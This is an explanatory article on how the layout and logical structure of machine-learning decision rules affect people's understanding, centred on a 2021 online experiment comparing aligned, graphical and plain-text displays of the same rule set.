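# How the layout and structure of decision rules affect human understanding and decisions: evidence from user studies

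## Decision rules and how researchers measure whether people understand them

A decision rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, then this outcome". Machine learning, which fits predictive programs called models to records of past cases, often produces such rules. Some models consist only of rules. Others, such as neural networks, are too large and complex for anyone to read, so researchers produce rules that approximate their behaviour. Both kinds of rules are meant for people to read, and since at least the 1980s researchers have run experiments to test how well people understand them. Participants answer questions about a set of rules, while researchers vary the rules' layout or logical structure and measure the effect on the answers.

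In the rule "If blood pressure is High and age is over 60, then stroke risk is High," blood pressure and age are features, the input variables of the model. Each condition is a predicate, which restricts one feature to certain values. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) defines a predicate as a feature, an operator and a value, so "age is over 60" becomes (age, >, 60). The predicates before "then" make up the antecedent, which holds only if all of them hold. The part after "then" is the outcome. A 70-year-old with high blood pressure satisfies this antecedent. The rule gives no prediction for a 50-year-old, so the model needs another way to cover that case.

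### One piece of logic in four forms

Suppose a clinic puts stroke risk at High for anyone who has already had a stroke, and for anyone over 60 with high blood pressure. Everyone else is Low. As a rule set, a collection of independent rules whose order has no meaning, the policy looks like this:

```
If prior stroke = Yes, then risk = High
If blood pressure = High and age > 60, then risk = High
If prior stroke = No and blood pressure = Normal, then risk = Low
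If prior stroke = No and age ≤ 60, then risk = Low
```

Shuffling the four lines changes nothing because each rule applies independently. This also means that several rules can apply to one patient, or none. If matching rules give different outcomes, the model needs a way to break the tie, and if no rule matches, it needs a default. In the experiments of Lakkaraju and colleagues, the model used a tie-break or a default for 14% to 22% of cases. The printed rules alone may not determine the prediction in those cases.

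A rule list avoids ties by fixing an order. Each rule applies only if no earlier one did:

```
If prior stroke = Yes, then risk = High
else if blood pressure = Normal, then risk = Low
else if age > 60, then risk = High
else risk = Low
```

These lines are shorter, but the third is easy to misread. It applies only to people over 60 who have had no stroke and have high blood pressure, although on its own it seems to apply to everybody over 60. Rules in real models can be misread in the same way. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) presents a rule list for one-year stroke risk, learned from the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Its first rule gives a risk of 58.9% for patients over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body). Its sixth gives 4.6% for patients aged 70 or under.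 A reader who applied the sixth rule to a 65-year-old with hemiplegia would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than ten.

A decision tree asks one question at a time and branches on the answer:

```
Prior stroke?
  Yes: High
  No:  Blood pressure?
         Normal: Low
         High:   Age over 60?
                   Yes: High
                   No:  Low
```

Every path from the top question to a final answer is a rule, and each patient follows exactly one path. Letham and colleagues note that any tree can be rewritten as a list, and that any list is a tree that branches on only one side, like this one.

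A decision table gives each feature a column and each combination of values a row:

| Prior stroke | Blood pressure | Age | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | any | any | High |
| No | Normal | any | Low |
| No | High | over 60 | High |
| No | High | 60 or under | Low |

No two rows here match the same patient. A rule set printed in columns looks like a decision table, but its rows can still overlap.

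All four versions give the same prediction for every patient, so if people do better with one of them, it must be because of its form.

### Where the rules come from

When the rules are themselves the model, a learning algorithm picks them from data, usually favoring fewer and shorter rules. For the stroke list, a typical example, the program first collected every combination of at most two conditions that at least 10% of the patients shared, which left roughly 2,200 candidates. It then searched for orderings that predicted well, favoring short lists. The resulting list had seven lines, counting the final "else". *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar method for rule sets.

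To build surrogate rules, researchers run a complex model on many cases, record its predictions, and train a simple model to reproduce them, as *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) describes. For the clinic, that would mean fitting rules to the neural network's prediction for each patient, not to whether the patient went on to have a stroke. The surrogate remains separate from the complex model, and the degree to which the two agree is its fidelity.

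A surrogate can be global or local. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use "global" for knowledge of the patterns present in general and "local" for the reasons behind one specific decision. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) built global surrogates from a small number of compact rule sets, each of which covers a well-defined region of the data. The best-known local method comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*. An anchor is a rule that nearly guarantees the model's prediction for one case, whatever the other features are. To test a candidate rule *A* for a case *x*, the program generates altered copies *z* of the case that still satisfy *A* and checks how often the model *f* gives the same answer:

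precision(*A*) = the share of copies *z* for which *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)

The rule counts as an anchor if this share meets a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. Among rules that meet it, the method selects the one with the widest coverage, meaning it applies to the largest share of cases. For one loan application, the anchor for the prediction of a model made of 400 decision trees had a single predicate: if the applicant's credit score is 649 or lower, then the model predicts a bad loan.

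Ribeiro and colleagues object to global surrogates, arguing that a simple model cannot capture all of a complex one and that the reader cannot tell where it fails. That is a fair worry, but local rules gain their precision by covering fewer cases. The anchor above, for example, does not explain the decision for an applicant with a score of 700.

### What a study changes and what it holds fixed

The content, logical organisation and display of decision rules can, at least in principle, change independently. Content covers which features appear, how many rules there are and how long each one is. The logic can be organised as a set, list, tree or table. Display covers choices such as whether predicates on the same feature share a column (feature alignment) and whether a predicate appears as text or as a small graphic (predicate encoding).

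In practice, studies can easily mix up the content, organisation and display of rules. Comparing a written rule list with a decision table changes both organisation and display, so if people do better with the table, the cause could be its exclusive rows or its columns. Content can also vary. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, a 2026 study of software that predicts risks of radiotherapy for breast cancer, compares participants' ratings of three outputs: the raw rules, a radar chart of contributing factors and a list of those factors with percentages. The chart and the list include weights calculated from the rules, so a preference for either would not be a preference for a way of displaying rules. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) kept the rules identical and varied only how they were drawn, so its experiment provides unusually clean evidence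 about display, but none about content or organisation.

### Why "rules are interpretable" is a claim to test

Much of the machine-learning literature treats rules as readable by definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim described the common attitude as "you'll know it when you see it" and asked whether all models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable. They accepted scoring models with a formula instead of testing them with people, but mainly where earlier experiments with people had validated the formula or the type of model. Formulas remain popular. *SR4-Fit* (Murali Krishnan and Hougen, 2026) introduces a "Rule Understandability Score" that combines the stability, compactness and complexity of a model's rules. These properties are desirable, but the score uses no data on whether people understand the rules.

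Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which they counted 128 (0.7%) that had tested their method on human participants. One reason researchers gave for skipping the test was that their method was explainable by design. The percentage is probably too low, because the search looked in titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" but not "user study", the phrase used in the abstract of *Interpretable Decision Sets*. An earlier survey that Suh and colleagues cite found evaluations with users in one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences. Even by that estimate, most claims of explainability have not been tested with users.

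There are also logical reasons to doubt that people understand a rule list just because they can see every rule. *No silver bullet* gives the example of a list with five yes-or-no features that predicts 1 for a case in which all five are "yes". The first two features are enough to explain the prediction, because whenever both are "yes", some rule in the list predicts 1. But the rule that applies to this case mentions all five, so a reader will naturally answer that all five were needed. According to *No silver bullet*, finding the shorter answer takes logical reasoning that may not come readily to the average decision maker.

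Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, show that a person can justify a rule set's prediction by hand if no two rules with different outcomes apply to the same case. They then checked the output of widely used rule-learning software and found such conflicts, along with predicates that could be removed without changing any prediction. The problem is worse in models that add up the contributions of many rules. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) describes families of nested thresholds in three models of this type. If one rule adds some risk above age 50 and another adds more above 60, each rule is easy to read, but there is no single age at which the model's prediction changes.

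None of this measures people. It identifies places where readers could go wrong, and only an experiment can show how often they do.

### Accuracy, time, confidence and effort

In 2021, Yuan and colleagues used four measures that are common in this research. Accuracy is the share of questions a participant answers correctly. Response time is how many seconds the participant takes to answer one question. Confidence is the participant's rating of how sure they are, from 1 to 5 in this study, and reported effort is a similar rating of how hard the work felt.

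Accuracy, response time and confidence are each misleading on their own. When nearly everyone answers correctly, accuracy cannot separate a good display from a poor one, so researchers have to compare response times. But a fast answer is of little value if it is wrong. Confidence matters most in combination with accuracy, because someone who is often sure and often mistaken has not understood the model. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore computed what they call human precision, which is the fraction of predictions a person gets right among the cases where they feel able to predict the model.

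The questions participants are asked matter as much as the measures used. In forward simulation, a participant sees a case and predicts by hand what the model will output. In a counterfactual task, the participant judges whether or how a changed input would change that output, for example what would have to be different for a High-risk patient to become Low. Forward simulation doesn't test understanding if the explanation contains the answer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) notes that some popular explanation methods print the predicted probability, so participants can just read it off. For this reason, an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) withheld the AI's classification during its 20 test questions.

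A good score on such questions is evidence that people understood the rules they saw, but if the rules are a surrogate, it does not show that they understood the model. Suppose the surrogate agrees with the neural network on 90 patients out of 100. A participant who applies its rules flawlessly will still mispredict the network's output for the other 10. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their work. They tested how people read rules, and they expected but did not show that faster reading leads to a better understanding of the model behind the rules.

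Forward simulation tests whether people can predict a model's output, which doesn't show whether they would make good decisions with it. A doctor could predict every output perfectly and still make a wrong diagnosis by trusting the model when it is wrong. Another doctor might understand only half the rules but notice that one of them makes no medical sense. To find out whether rules improve decisions, researchers have to let people make decisions with the AI's advice in view and compare those decisions with the correct answers.

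### Reading the numbers

Many of these experiments use a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one version of the rules. In the user study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, 47 students answered questions about either a rule set or a rule list. This design prevents people from carrying over what they learned from one version to the next. But because the groups contain different people, some quicker than others, researchers assign participants at random and need enough of them for such differences to even out.

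The simplest result is an effect size in original units. If people take 40 seconds on average with one display and 30 with another, the effect is −10 seconds, and a reader can judge whether 10 seconds matter. Another sample of people would have given a somewhat different figure, so researchers add a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true difference in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. An interval from −14 to −6 seconds suggests a real gain of uncertain size, while one from −22 to +2 is compatible with no gain. Yuan and colleagues obtained their intervals by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws new samples from the existing participants, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference each time to see how much it varies. They left out p-values because these can lead readers to sort results into "effect" and "no effect" and forget how large the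 difference was.

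## Four choices in displaying a rule set and the reading steps they affect

Software usually prints a rule set as text, one rule per line. In March 2021, Yuan and colleagues identified four things a designer can change about such a list without changing its logic: whether predicates on the same feature share a column, the order of the features, the order of the rules, and the form in which each predicate appears. They call these choices visual factors, and for each one they considered which steps of reading a rule set it should make easier.

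Yuan and colleagues studied only flat rule sets, in which no rule sits inside another, because many algorithms produce no hierarchy and a tree is easy to write out as flat rules. They also left out statistical properties, such as the number of cases a rule covers, because they wanted displays that help people reason from features to outcomes and back. Their later work on surrogate rules does use a hierarchy, and it keeps the alignment in a display called a Feature-Aligned Tree.

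A small imaginary model is enough to show the four factors. It predicts the risk of a disease from the levels of four minerals in a person's blood, each of which can be Low, Medium or High:

```
R1  If Calcium is High and Zinc is Low, then risk is High
R2  If Iron is High and Calcium is Medium or High, then risk is High
R3  If Zinc is High and Magnesium is Low, then risk is High
R4  If Magnesium is High and Calcium is High, then risk is Low
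R5  If Iron is Low and Zinc is Medium, then risk is Low
R6  If Magnesium is Medium and Iron is Low, then risk is Low
```

### The four visual factors

The list above is unaligned: Calcium comes first in R1 but second in R2 and R4. With feature alignment, the same six rules form a table with one column for each feature:

| Rule | Calcium | Iron | Magnesium | Zinc | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
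| R1 | High | | | Low | High |
| R2 | Medium or High | High | | | High |
| R3 | | | Low | High | High |
| R4 | High | | High | | Low |
| R5 | | Low | | Medium | Low |
| R6 | | Low | Medium | | Low |

An empty cell means that the rule places no restriction on that feature.

Feature ordering is the order of the columns in a table, or of the predicates within each rule in a text list. The columns above are in alphabetical order. Yuan and colleagues suggest putting the features that occur in the most rules on the left, so that readers can concentrate on a smaller area. That would not help here, because each mineral occurs in three rules.

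Rule ordering is the sequence in which the rules appear. The designer of a rule set can choose it purely to help the reader. Both versions above put the high-risk rules first.

Predicate encoding, the choice between text and graphics, also allows a combination of the two.

The 2021 experiment varied only alignment and encoding. In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, a shorter paper on the same work, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) explain that they fixed the order of the rules and features because a designer can apply any order to any display and different orders suit different purposes. They sorted the rules by outcome and the features by frequency. Their claims about ordering are therefore based on reasoning, while those about alignment and encoding are also supported by data.

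### Predicates as text, graphics or both

Symbolic encoding uses words and logical symbols, as in "Calcium is High" or "age > 60". Graphical encoding uses a picture instead, and hybrid encoding combines the two.

Drawing a predicate is harder than drawing a data value. A person's Calcium level is a single value, whereas "Calcium is Medium or High" permits two of the three possible levels. Yuan and colleagues' solution is a strip with a place for every value the feature can take. The filled places show which values satisfy the predicate. In rough form, their approach looks like this:

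| Type of feature | Possible values | Symbolic | Graphical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | red, green, blue | colour is green | □■□ |
| Ordinal | Low, Medium, High | Calcium is Medium or High | □■■ |
| Numerical | 0 to 1 | 0.3 < rate < 0.9 | □□□■■■■■■□ |

Categorical values have no natural order, so the reader has to learn which place on the strip stands for which category. Ordinal values run from left to right, so a filled place further to the right means a higher level. For a numerical feature, the strip is a scale and the filled part shows the permitted range. A hybrid version would print "Medium or High", or an abbreviation, beside the strip.

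Readers can understand text immediately, at least when a designer uses full words or obvious letters such as L, M and H. Text is harder to search and compare, especially when it contains numbers. A reader has to compare the limits to see that "0.3 < rate < 0.9" overlaps with "0.1 < rate < 0.4", but the overlap is visible when the ranges are drawn as strips, one above the other. However, readers may be unsure what an unfamiliar strip means, and they cannot tell a limit of 0.30 from one of 0.32 on a short strip. Yuan and colleagues expected the hybrid form to combine the strengths of text and graphics, though it also gives the reader more to look at. In their experiment, the choice of encoding affected speed much less than alignment did.

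### Why position shows the value and colour repeats it

In these strips, the position of the filled cells shows the value. Yuan and colleagues based this choice on the cartographer Jacques Bertin's ranking of visual properties and on the common view that position is the most effective of them. They also chose position because it can show sets and ranges as easily as single values. With dot size, a designer could use a large dot for High and a small one for Low, but no single size would naturally mean "Medium or High".

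A second version of the design adds colour, which repeats what position already shows, so a reader who ignores the colours or cannot distinguish them loses no information. Colour is meant to help readers spot similar values in different rules, such as all the rules that require a very high level of some mineral, without inspecting each strip.

Recent experiments on perception broadly support this division of labour. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), 105 people estimated values from simple marks without axes or labels. They were most accurate when judging the position of a point along a single line, less accurate when comparing points on two parallel lines, and less accurate still when the lines did not start at the same place. This is a reason to combine graphical predicates with alignment, since strips in the same column start at the same place and strips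 scattered through a text list do not. *Studying the Separability of Visual Channel Pairs in Symbol Maps* (2026) cites a review of 59 papers which similarly found that position consistently supports accurate judgments, while the usefulness of colour, size and shape depends on the task.

Lee and colleagues also flashed 20 marks on a screen for a tenth of a second and asked whether one was different. People were very good at detecting a different hue, such as a blue mark among red ones, and clearly worse at detecting a difference in lightness or saturation. A designer who wants extreme values to stand out should therefore probably use different hues rather than paler and darker shades of one colour. But finding something in a column of mixed predicates is harder than this task, in which participants knew which property to watch and all the other marks were identical.

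The evidence on redundant coding is less consistent. In *Redundant is Not Redundant*, Tseng, Quadri and colleagues (2026) asked people which category in a scatterplot showed the strongest correlation. People were more accurate when the categories differed in both colour and shape than when they differed in only one, and the benefit was largest with five to eight categories. Some earlier studies they review found little or no benefit. With only three levels, as in the mineral example, colour may not add much.

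Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, object to using such rankings to choose designs at all. They argue that people often respond to patterns in an image instead of decoding its marks one at a time, so a ranking based on simple judgments is a poor guide to how well a display works. The rankings discourage rainbow colour scales, for example. But when people had to pick the odd one out of four maps, a rainbow scale worked best if the maps differed in overall distribution, while a single-hue scale worked best if they differed in a local detail.

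How far this objection applies to rules depends on the reader's task. A reader looking up one predicate decodes a single mark, much as the ranking studies assume. Scanning a column for a common value means looking at a pattern, which depends on the rules as well as the design. The rankings were a sensible starting point for Yuan and colleagues, but only tests with actual rules can show whether the strips help.

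### From a person's values to a prediction

Yuan and colleagues assume that people mainly use rule sets for two kinds of inference. In prediction estimation, the reader starts from given feature values and works out the likely outcome. In prediction characterization, the reader starts from an outcome and works out which feature values are typical of it. To see where a better display could help, they carried out a hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a task into smaller and smaller steps:

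| Task | Step | Factors that should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Find rules that mention the given features | Feature alignment, feature ordering |
| Estimation | Among these, find rules whose values match | Predicate encoding |
| Estimation | Compare the outcomes of the matching rules | Rule ordering, outcome encoding |
| Estimation | Estimate the most likely prediction | Rule ordering, outcome encoding |
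| Characterization | Find rules with the given outcome | Rule ordering, outcome encoding |
| Characterization | Find features these rules have in common | Feature alignment, feature ordering |
| Characterization | Find values they have in common | Feature alignment, predicate encoding |
| Characterization | Find combinations of values that recur | Feature alignment, feature ordering, predicate encoding |

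Outcome encoding is predicate encoding applied to the "then" part of a rule. An outcome such as "Risk is High" is also a predicate, so a designer can write it, draw it or do both.

To find the most common prediction among the rules that match a person with High Calcium, the reader first has to find the rules that mention Calcium. In the text list, Calcium can be in either position or absent, so the reader has to check every rule. In the table, the reader finds the Calcium column and follows it down to the entries for R1, R2 and R4. A sensible column order makes the right column easier to find.

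The next step is to check the values. R1 and R4 require High, and R2 accepts Medium or High, so all three match. R2 is the one most likely to cause a mistake in text form, because a reader searching for "High" meets the word "Medium" first. In graphical form, the rightmost place is filled in all three:

```
R1  □□■
R2  □■■
R4  □□■
```

Yuan and colleagues list only predicate encoding for this step. Alignment probably helps too, since it puts the values to be checked directly above one another, and Yuan and colleagues list it for the similar step of finding common values in characterization.

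The reader then compares the outcomes. R1 and R2 predict High risk and R4 predicts Low, so the most common prediction is High. Because the rules are ordered by outcome, the reader can also get this answer by noticing that two matches are in the top half of the table and one is in the bottom half.

This answer is a count of rules, and it may differ from what the model would predict for a particular person. Yuan and colleagues have in mind someone like a doctor who is thinking about a typical patient and knows only some of the values. R1 counts as a match because its Calcium predicate holds, although it also requires Low Zinc. A person with High Calcium, High Magnesium, Low Iron and Medium Zinc satisfies only R4 and R5, which both predict Low risk. Prediction estimation from partial information is therefore a different task from forward simulation of a complete case, and a good score on one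 does not guarantee a good score on the other.

Research on visual comparison suggests why shared columns should help. In *Spatial Alignment Facilitates Visual Comparison in Children*, Zheng, Matlen and Gentner (2022) showed six- and eight-year-olds pairs of patterns, each made of three coloured items or shapes, and asked whether the two patterns were the same. The children were faster and more accurate when the matching items were next to each other, with no competing items in between. Matlen and colleagues found the same in adults in 2020. In the table, the nearest entry above or below a Calcium predicate is always another Calcium predicate. In the text list, the phrase directly below "Calcium is High" in R1 is "Iron is High", the kind of competing item that slowed people down.

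Work on comparing strings of characters, such as bank account numbers, provides some weaker support. *Usable String Matching by Humans through Overlaid Presentation* (Blanchard, Selker and colleagues, 2026) found that people compared two strings up to 27% faster when one was above the other than when they were side by side, with no significant difference in accuracy. But text lists also place rules above one another, so this result doesn't test what alignment adds.

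### From a prediction back to typical values

In prediction characterization, a reader might want to know what is typical of people at High risk. The relevant rules are R1, R2 and R3. Sorting the rules by outcome puts these three together at the top. If the rules were shuffled, the reader would have to check the outcome of all six rules and remember which ones predict High risk.

The reader looks for features that occur more than once in the block. Calcium and Zinc each occur twice, while Iron and Magnesium each occur once. To find this in the table, the reader only has to count the filled cells in each column, whereas the text list requires keeping a running count for each of the four names.

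Rules can share a feature without sharing a value. The two Zinc predicates are Low and High, which do not overlap. The two Calcium predicates are High and "Medium or High", which both include High, so High is the most typical Calcium value in the high-risk rules.

The last step is to look for combinations, such as High Calcium with Low Zinc, that occur in more than one rule. There are none here, because no two of the three rules share a pair of features. This step is the most demanding because the reader must follow rows and columns at the same time. Column order also affects it, since a recurring pair is easier to notice in neighbouring columns than in distant ones.

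High Calcium is typical of the high-risk rules, but R4 also requires it and predicts Low risk. A reader who looked only at the high-risk block could easily overestimate how strongly High Calcium indicates high risk.

The two tasks can also favour different rule orders. Sorting by outcome is ideal for characterization. For a question about High Calcium, sorting by the Calcium predicate would be more useful because it would put R1, R2 and R4 together. A printed table can have only one order, but software can offer several. For example, the tool described in *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic* (Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan, 2026) can sort its rules by feature or by outcome.

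### How much there is to read

Counting the items a reader checks gives an idea of how much searching alignment could save. Suppose a reader answering the High Calcium question checks every feature name in the text list, then the value in each rule that mentions Calcium. In the table, the same reader checks every column header, then every cell in the Calcium column. These counts illustrate the most a methodical reader would have to look at. They do not measure eye movements or time.

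In the six-rule example, the reader goes through 15 items in the list (12 feature names and 3 values) and 10 in the table (4 headers and 6 cells, half of them empty). The table therefore makes a small saving of 5 items, and the reader still has 3 outcomes to compare in either format.

The difference in reading effort between a text list and a table grows with the size of the rule set. Yuan and colleagues tested people on 18 rules over 8 features, with at most 3 predicates per rule. A text list of that size contains up to 54 feature names, and the reader still has to check the values in the matching rules. In a table, the reader has to look at 8 headers and 18 cells, or 26 items, and those cells already contain the values.

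More generally, if there are *r* rules with up to *p* predicates each and *f* features in total, the comparison for a question about one feature is between

names to check in the list: *r* × *p*

headers and cells to check in the table: *f* + *r*

If we ignore the extra values in the list, the table requires less reading when *f* is smaller than *r* × (*p* − 1). With 18 rules of three predicates each, this is true for up to 35 features. If every rule has only one predicate, the table never requires less reading.

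The table's advantage also shrinks when a question involves more features. With two features, the reader of the 18-rule table checks 8 headers and the 36 cells in two columns, or 44 items, compared with 54 names in the list. With three features, the total rises to 62, more than the list's 54. In practice, the table is likely to do better than these figures suggest, because a reader can skip an empty cell at a glance but has to read a name to rule it out.

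Part of the saving comes from consistent ordering, which is also possible in plain text. If a designer listed the predicates in each of the six rules alphabetically, Calcium would come first wherever it occurred. A reader looking for Calcium would check only the first name in each rule, 6 names instead of 12. The benefit would be smaller for Iron and Magnesium, which could still come either first or second. This ordering takes up no extra space, so it is a reasonable option where a table will not fit.

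### What alignment costs

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that aligned displays are substantially less compact than text. A table of 18 rules and 8 features has 144 cells. If each rule has at most 3 predicates, at most 54 cells are filled and at least 90 are empty.

The problem gets worse as the number of features grows, even if the rules stay short. With 50 features and at most 3 predicates per rule, at most 6% of the cells would be filled, and the table would be too wide for most screens. A single text entry such as "Medium or High" also widens the whole column, while a strip with three places takes up the same small space for every predicate. Graphical encoding can therefore recover some of the space that alignment uses.

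The table also makes individual rules harder to read. In the text list, R1's condition is one continuous phrase, "Calcium is High and Zinc is Low", but in the table two empty cells separate its halves. With eight feature columns, up to six empty cells can separate two predicates of the same rule, and the reader may lose track of the row. Plain text may well be better for someone who wants to understand one rule without comparing it with others.

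Distance between predicates may also weaken the impression that they belong together. In *Gestalt Reasoning with Conjunctions and Disjunctions*, Dumitru and Joergensen (2016) showed people two coloured disks with a description such as "the purple and the green" or "the purple or the green". People associated "and" with disks that were close together and "or" with disks that were far apart. The predicates in a rule are joined by "and", but a wide row gives them the spacing that people associate with "or". Coloured disks are very different from medical rules, so this result doesn't show that readers would misread a table's logic, but it is a reason to keep a rule's predicates close together where possible.

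Designers can often shorten the gaps within rules by ordering the columns by frequency, which puts the most used features next to each other. They can also adjust the spacing between rows and columns. *Similarity and Dissimilarity in Perceptual Organization* describes how people see an evenly spaced grid of dots sometimes as rows and sometimes as columns, and how unequal spacing makes one or the other more prominent. Narrow gaps between columns and wider gaps between rows should therefore suit readers who mostly check single rules, while the reverse should suit those who mostly compare values down a column across many rules.

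## The 2021 experiment on feature alignment and predicate encoding

In an online experiment with 338 people, Yuan and colleagues tested whether aligned and graphical displays are quicker to read. They presented the experiment in a short paper at IEEE VIS, a data visualization conference, in October 2021.

### Four displays of the same 18 rules

The experiment had four groups, and each participant saw only one display:

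| Group | Predicate encoding | Layout | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU | symbolic | unaligned | 73 |
| SA | symbolic | aligned | 78 |
| GA | graphical | aligned | 75 |
| HA | hybrid | aligned | 77 |

Yuan and colleagues used SU, the ordinary text list, as the baseline to find out how much a designer could improve on current practice. SU and SA differ only in alignment, so comparing them isolates its effect. SA, GA and HA all have the aligned layout, so comparing them shows the effect of predicate encoding.

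Every group read the same 18 rules over 8 features, and each rule predicted either high or low risk. All the features were ordinal, because ordinal values share some properties with categories and some with numbers. A pilot study suggested that a rule set of this size was neither too simple nor too complex. The high-risk rules came first in all four displays.

The researchers generated the rules by running the rule-learning algorithm of Wang and colleagues on real diabetes records, with features such as age, glucose and body mass index. In a pilot with the original feature names, participants could answer by intuition and paid little attention to the display. For example, someone who knows that high blood sugar goes with diabetes can answer a question about glucose without reading the rules.

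The researchers therefore renamed everything and told participants that the data were fictitious and the disease hypothetical. According to *Rule Empirical Study*, the online repository of the study's materials, glucose became magnesium, body mass index became vitamin A, age became copper, and "diabetic" became "High Risk".

Renaming makes the comparison between displays much cleaner, but it keeps participants from using prior knowledge, as real readers would. A doctor can connect "glucose is High" with what she knows and remember it while reading on, whereas "Magnesium is High" was only a label to the participants. Layout may matter less to readers who know what the rules mean, but this experiment cannot show whether it does.

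### Ten scored questions per person

Yuan and colleagues recruited participants from the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a platform where people take part in studies for pay. They accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 99% and paid each participant $4 for about 25 minutes.

Participants first watched a four-minute video about basic machine-learning concepts and how to read their display, then took a quiz. Next they saw example questions and answered simplified ones about a smaller rule set, which had 6 rules over 5 features from credit-risk data. They had to pass both the quiz and the simplified questions to reach the test.

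The test had six questions on prediction estimation and six on prediction characterization. The first question of each type was practice, which left five scored questions per task. Each question had three possible answers, one of them correct, and participants rated their confidence in every answer. At the end, they gave a single rating of how much effort the whole test had taken.

In a typical estimation question, participants had to find the most common prediction among the rules whose conditions matched a person with High Calcium. In a typical characterization question, they had to find the most common value of Magnesium in the high-risk rules. Yuan and colleagues made some questions harder by asking about two features at once, a range such as "medium or high", or medium values, which pilot participants had found harder to pick out than extreme ones.

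The sample characterization question names the feature, so readers don't have to discover which features the high-risk rules share, even though the researchers' own task analysis includes that step. Such questions test how well people compare values within a feature, but provide little evidence of how well they notice which features recur.

Yuan and colleagues preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses, design and planned analysis in advance. They expected alignment to have the largest effect on response time, with SU much slower than the three aligned displays. Among those three, they expected HA to be somewhat faster than SA and GA. They expected no substantial differences in accuracy. They also expected SU to produce the highest confidence, because a text list is familiar, and by far the highest reported effort.

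The plan also set limits on response time. The researchers excluded anyone who took less than 5 seconds per question, or more than 100 seconds on estimation or 120 on characterization. They analysed the remaining 303 people.

### How much time alignment saved

These are the differences between each aligned group and SU. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so 0.03 is three percentage points.

| Measure | SA − SU | GA − SU | HA − SU |
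|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation: response time | −18.40 s | −19.35 s | −18.63 s |
| Estimation: accuracy | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Estimation: confidence (1–5) | +0.25 | +0.21 | +0.18 |
| Characterization: response time | −7.44 s | −11.49 s | −9.90 s |
| Characterization: accuracy | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Characterization: confidence (1–5) | +0.12 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Effort rating for the whole test (1–5) | −0.27 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

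On estimation, people with the text list averaged over 40 seconds per question, and people with any of the aligned displays averaged less than 30. The aligned displays therefore saved between 38% and 48% of the time. The lower figure assumes that the SA group averaged just under 30 seconds. The SU group, which was 18.40 seconds slower, would then have averaged about 48 seconds, and 18.40 is 38% of that. The higher figure assumes that the SU group averaged just over 40 seconds, in which case the largest saving, 19.35 seconds, is 48%.

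For characterization, participants also took around 40 seconds per question with the text list. Aligned text reduced this time by about 19%, hybrid predicates by about 25% and graphical predicates by about 29%.

Could the estimation result be an accident of who ended up in which group? Yuan and colleagues show the 95% confidence intervals as bars in their charts and do not print them as numbers, but the group sizes are enough to answer the question. The margin of error on a difference between two groups depends on their sizes, *n*₁ and *n*₂, and on the standard deviation *σ*, a measure of how much individual people's average times vary:

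95% margin ≈ 1.96 × *σ* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

With 73 people in SU and 78 in SA, the margin is about 0.32 × *σ*. It would reach 18.40 seconds only if *σ* were about 58 seconds. But every remaining participant took between 5 and 100 seconds per question, so *σ* cannot be above about 48 seconds. Chance differences between the groups are therefore not a credible explanation for the estimation result.

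The same formula requires *σ* to be below about 23 seconds for the 7.44 seconds that aligned text saved on characterization. That is likely when the averages are 40 seconds or less, though the exclusion limits alone do not guarantee it. Yuan and colleagues describe the saving on this task as at least 5 seconds.

Aligning the text saved more than twice as much time on estimation as on characterization, probably in part because of the order of the rules. The high-risk rules were all at the top, so a reader with a question about them could go straight to that block and search fewer feature names, even in the text list. For an estimation question, the reader had to go through all 18 rules.

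Both tasks still took about the same time with the text list, so characterization must have involved some other extra work. That work may well have been counting how often Low, Medium and High occur, which alignment makes easier but doesn't eliminate.

These savings are per question, and Yuan and colleagues point out that understanding a rule set takes many such inferences. Saving 19 seconds on each of 30 estimation questions would add up to about nine and a half minutes.

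### Accuracy, confidence and effort

Accuracy hardly changed, as the researchers had expected. The largest difference was three percentage points, or one more correct answer for every seven people who answered the five estimation questions.

Yuan and colleagues designed the questions to measure efficiency more than correctness, and accuracy on estimation was very close to 100% in every group. The experiment is good evidence that people can answer questions like these faster without making more mistakes, but it could not have shown a large improvement in accuracy, even if alignment would produce one on harder questions.

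Accuracy on characterization was also high. The fastest group, GA, was two points less accurate than SU, or one fewer correct answer for every ten people. This difference is too small to suggest that the GA group was fast because it was careless, but it would be worth checking again in a harder test.

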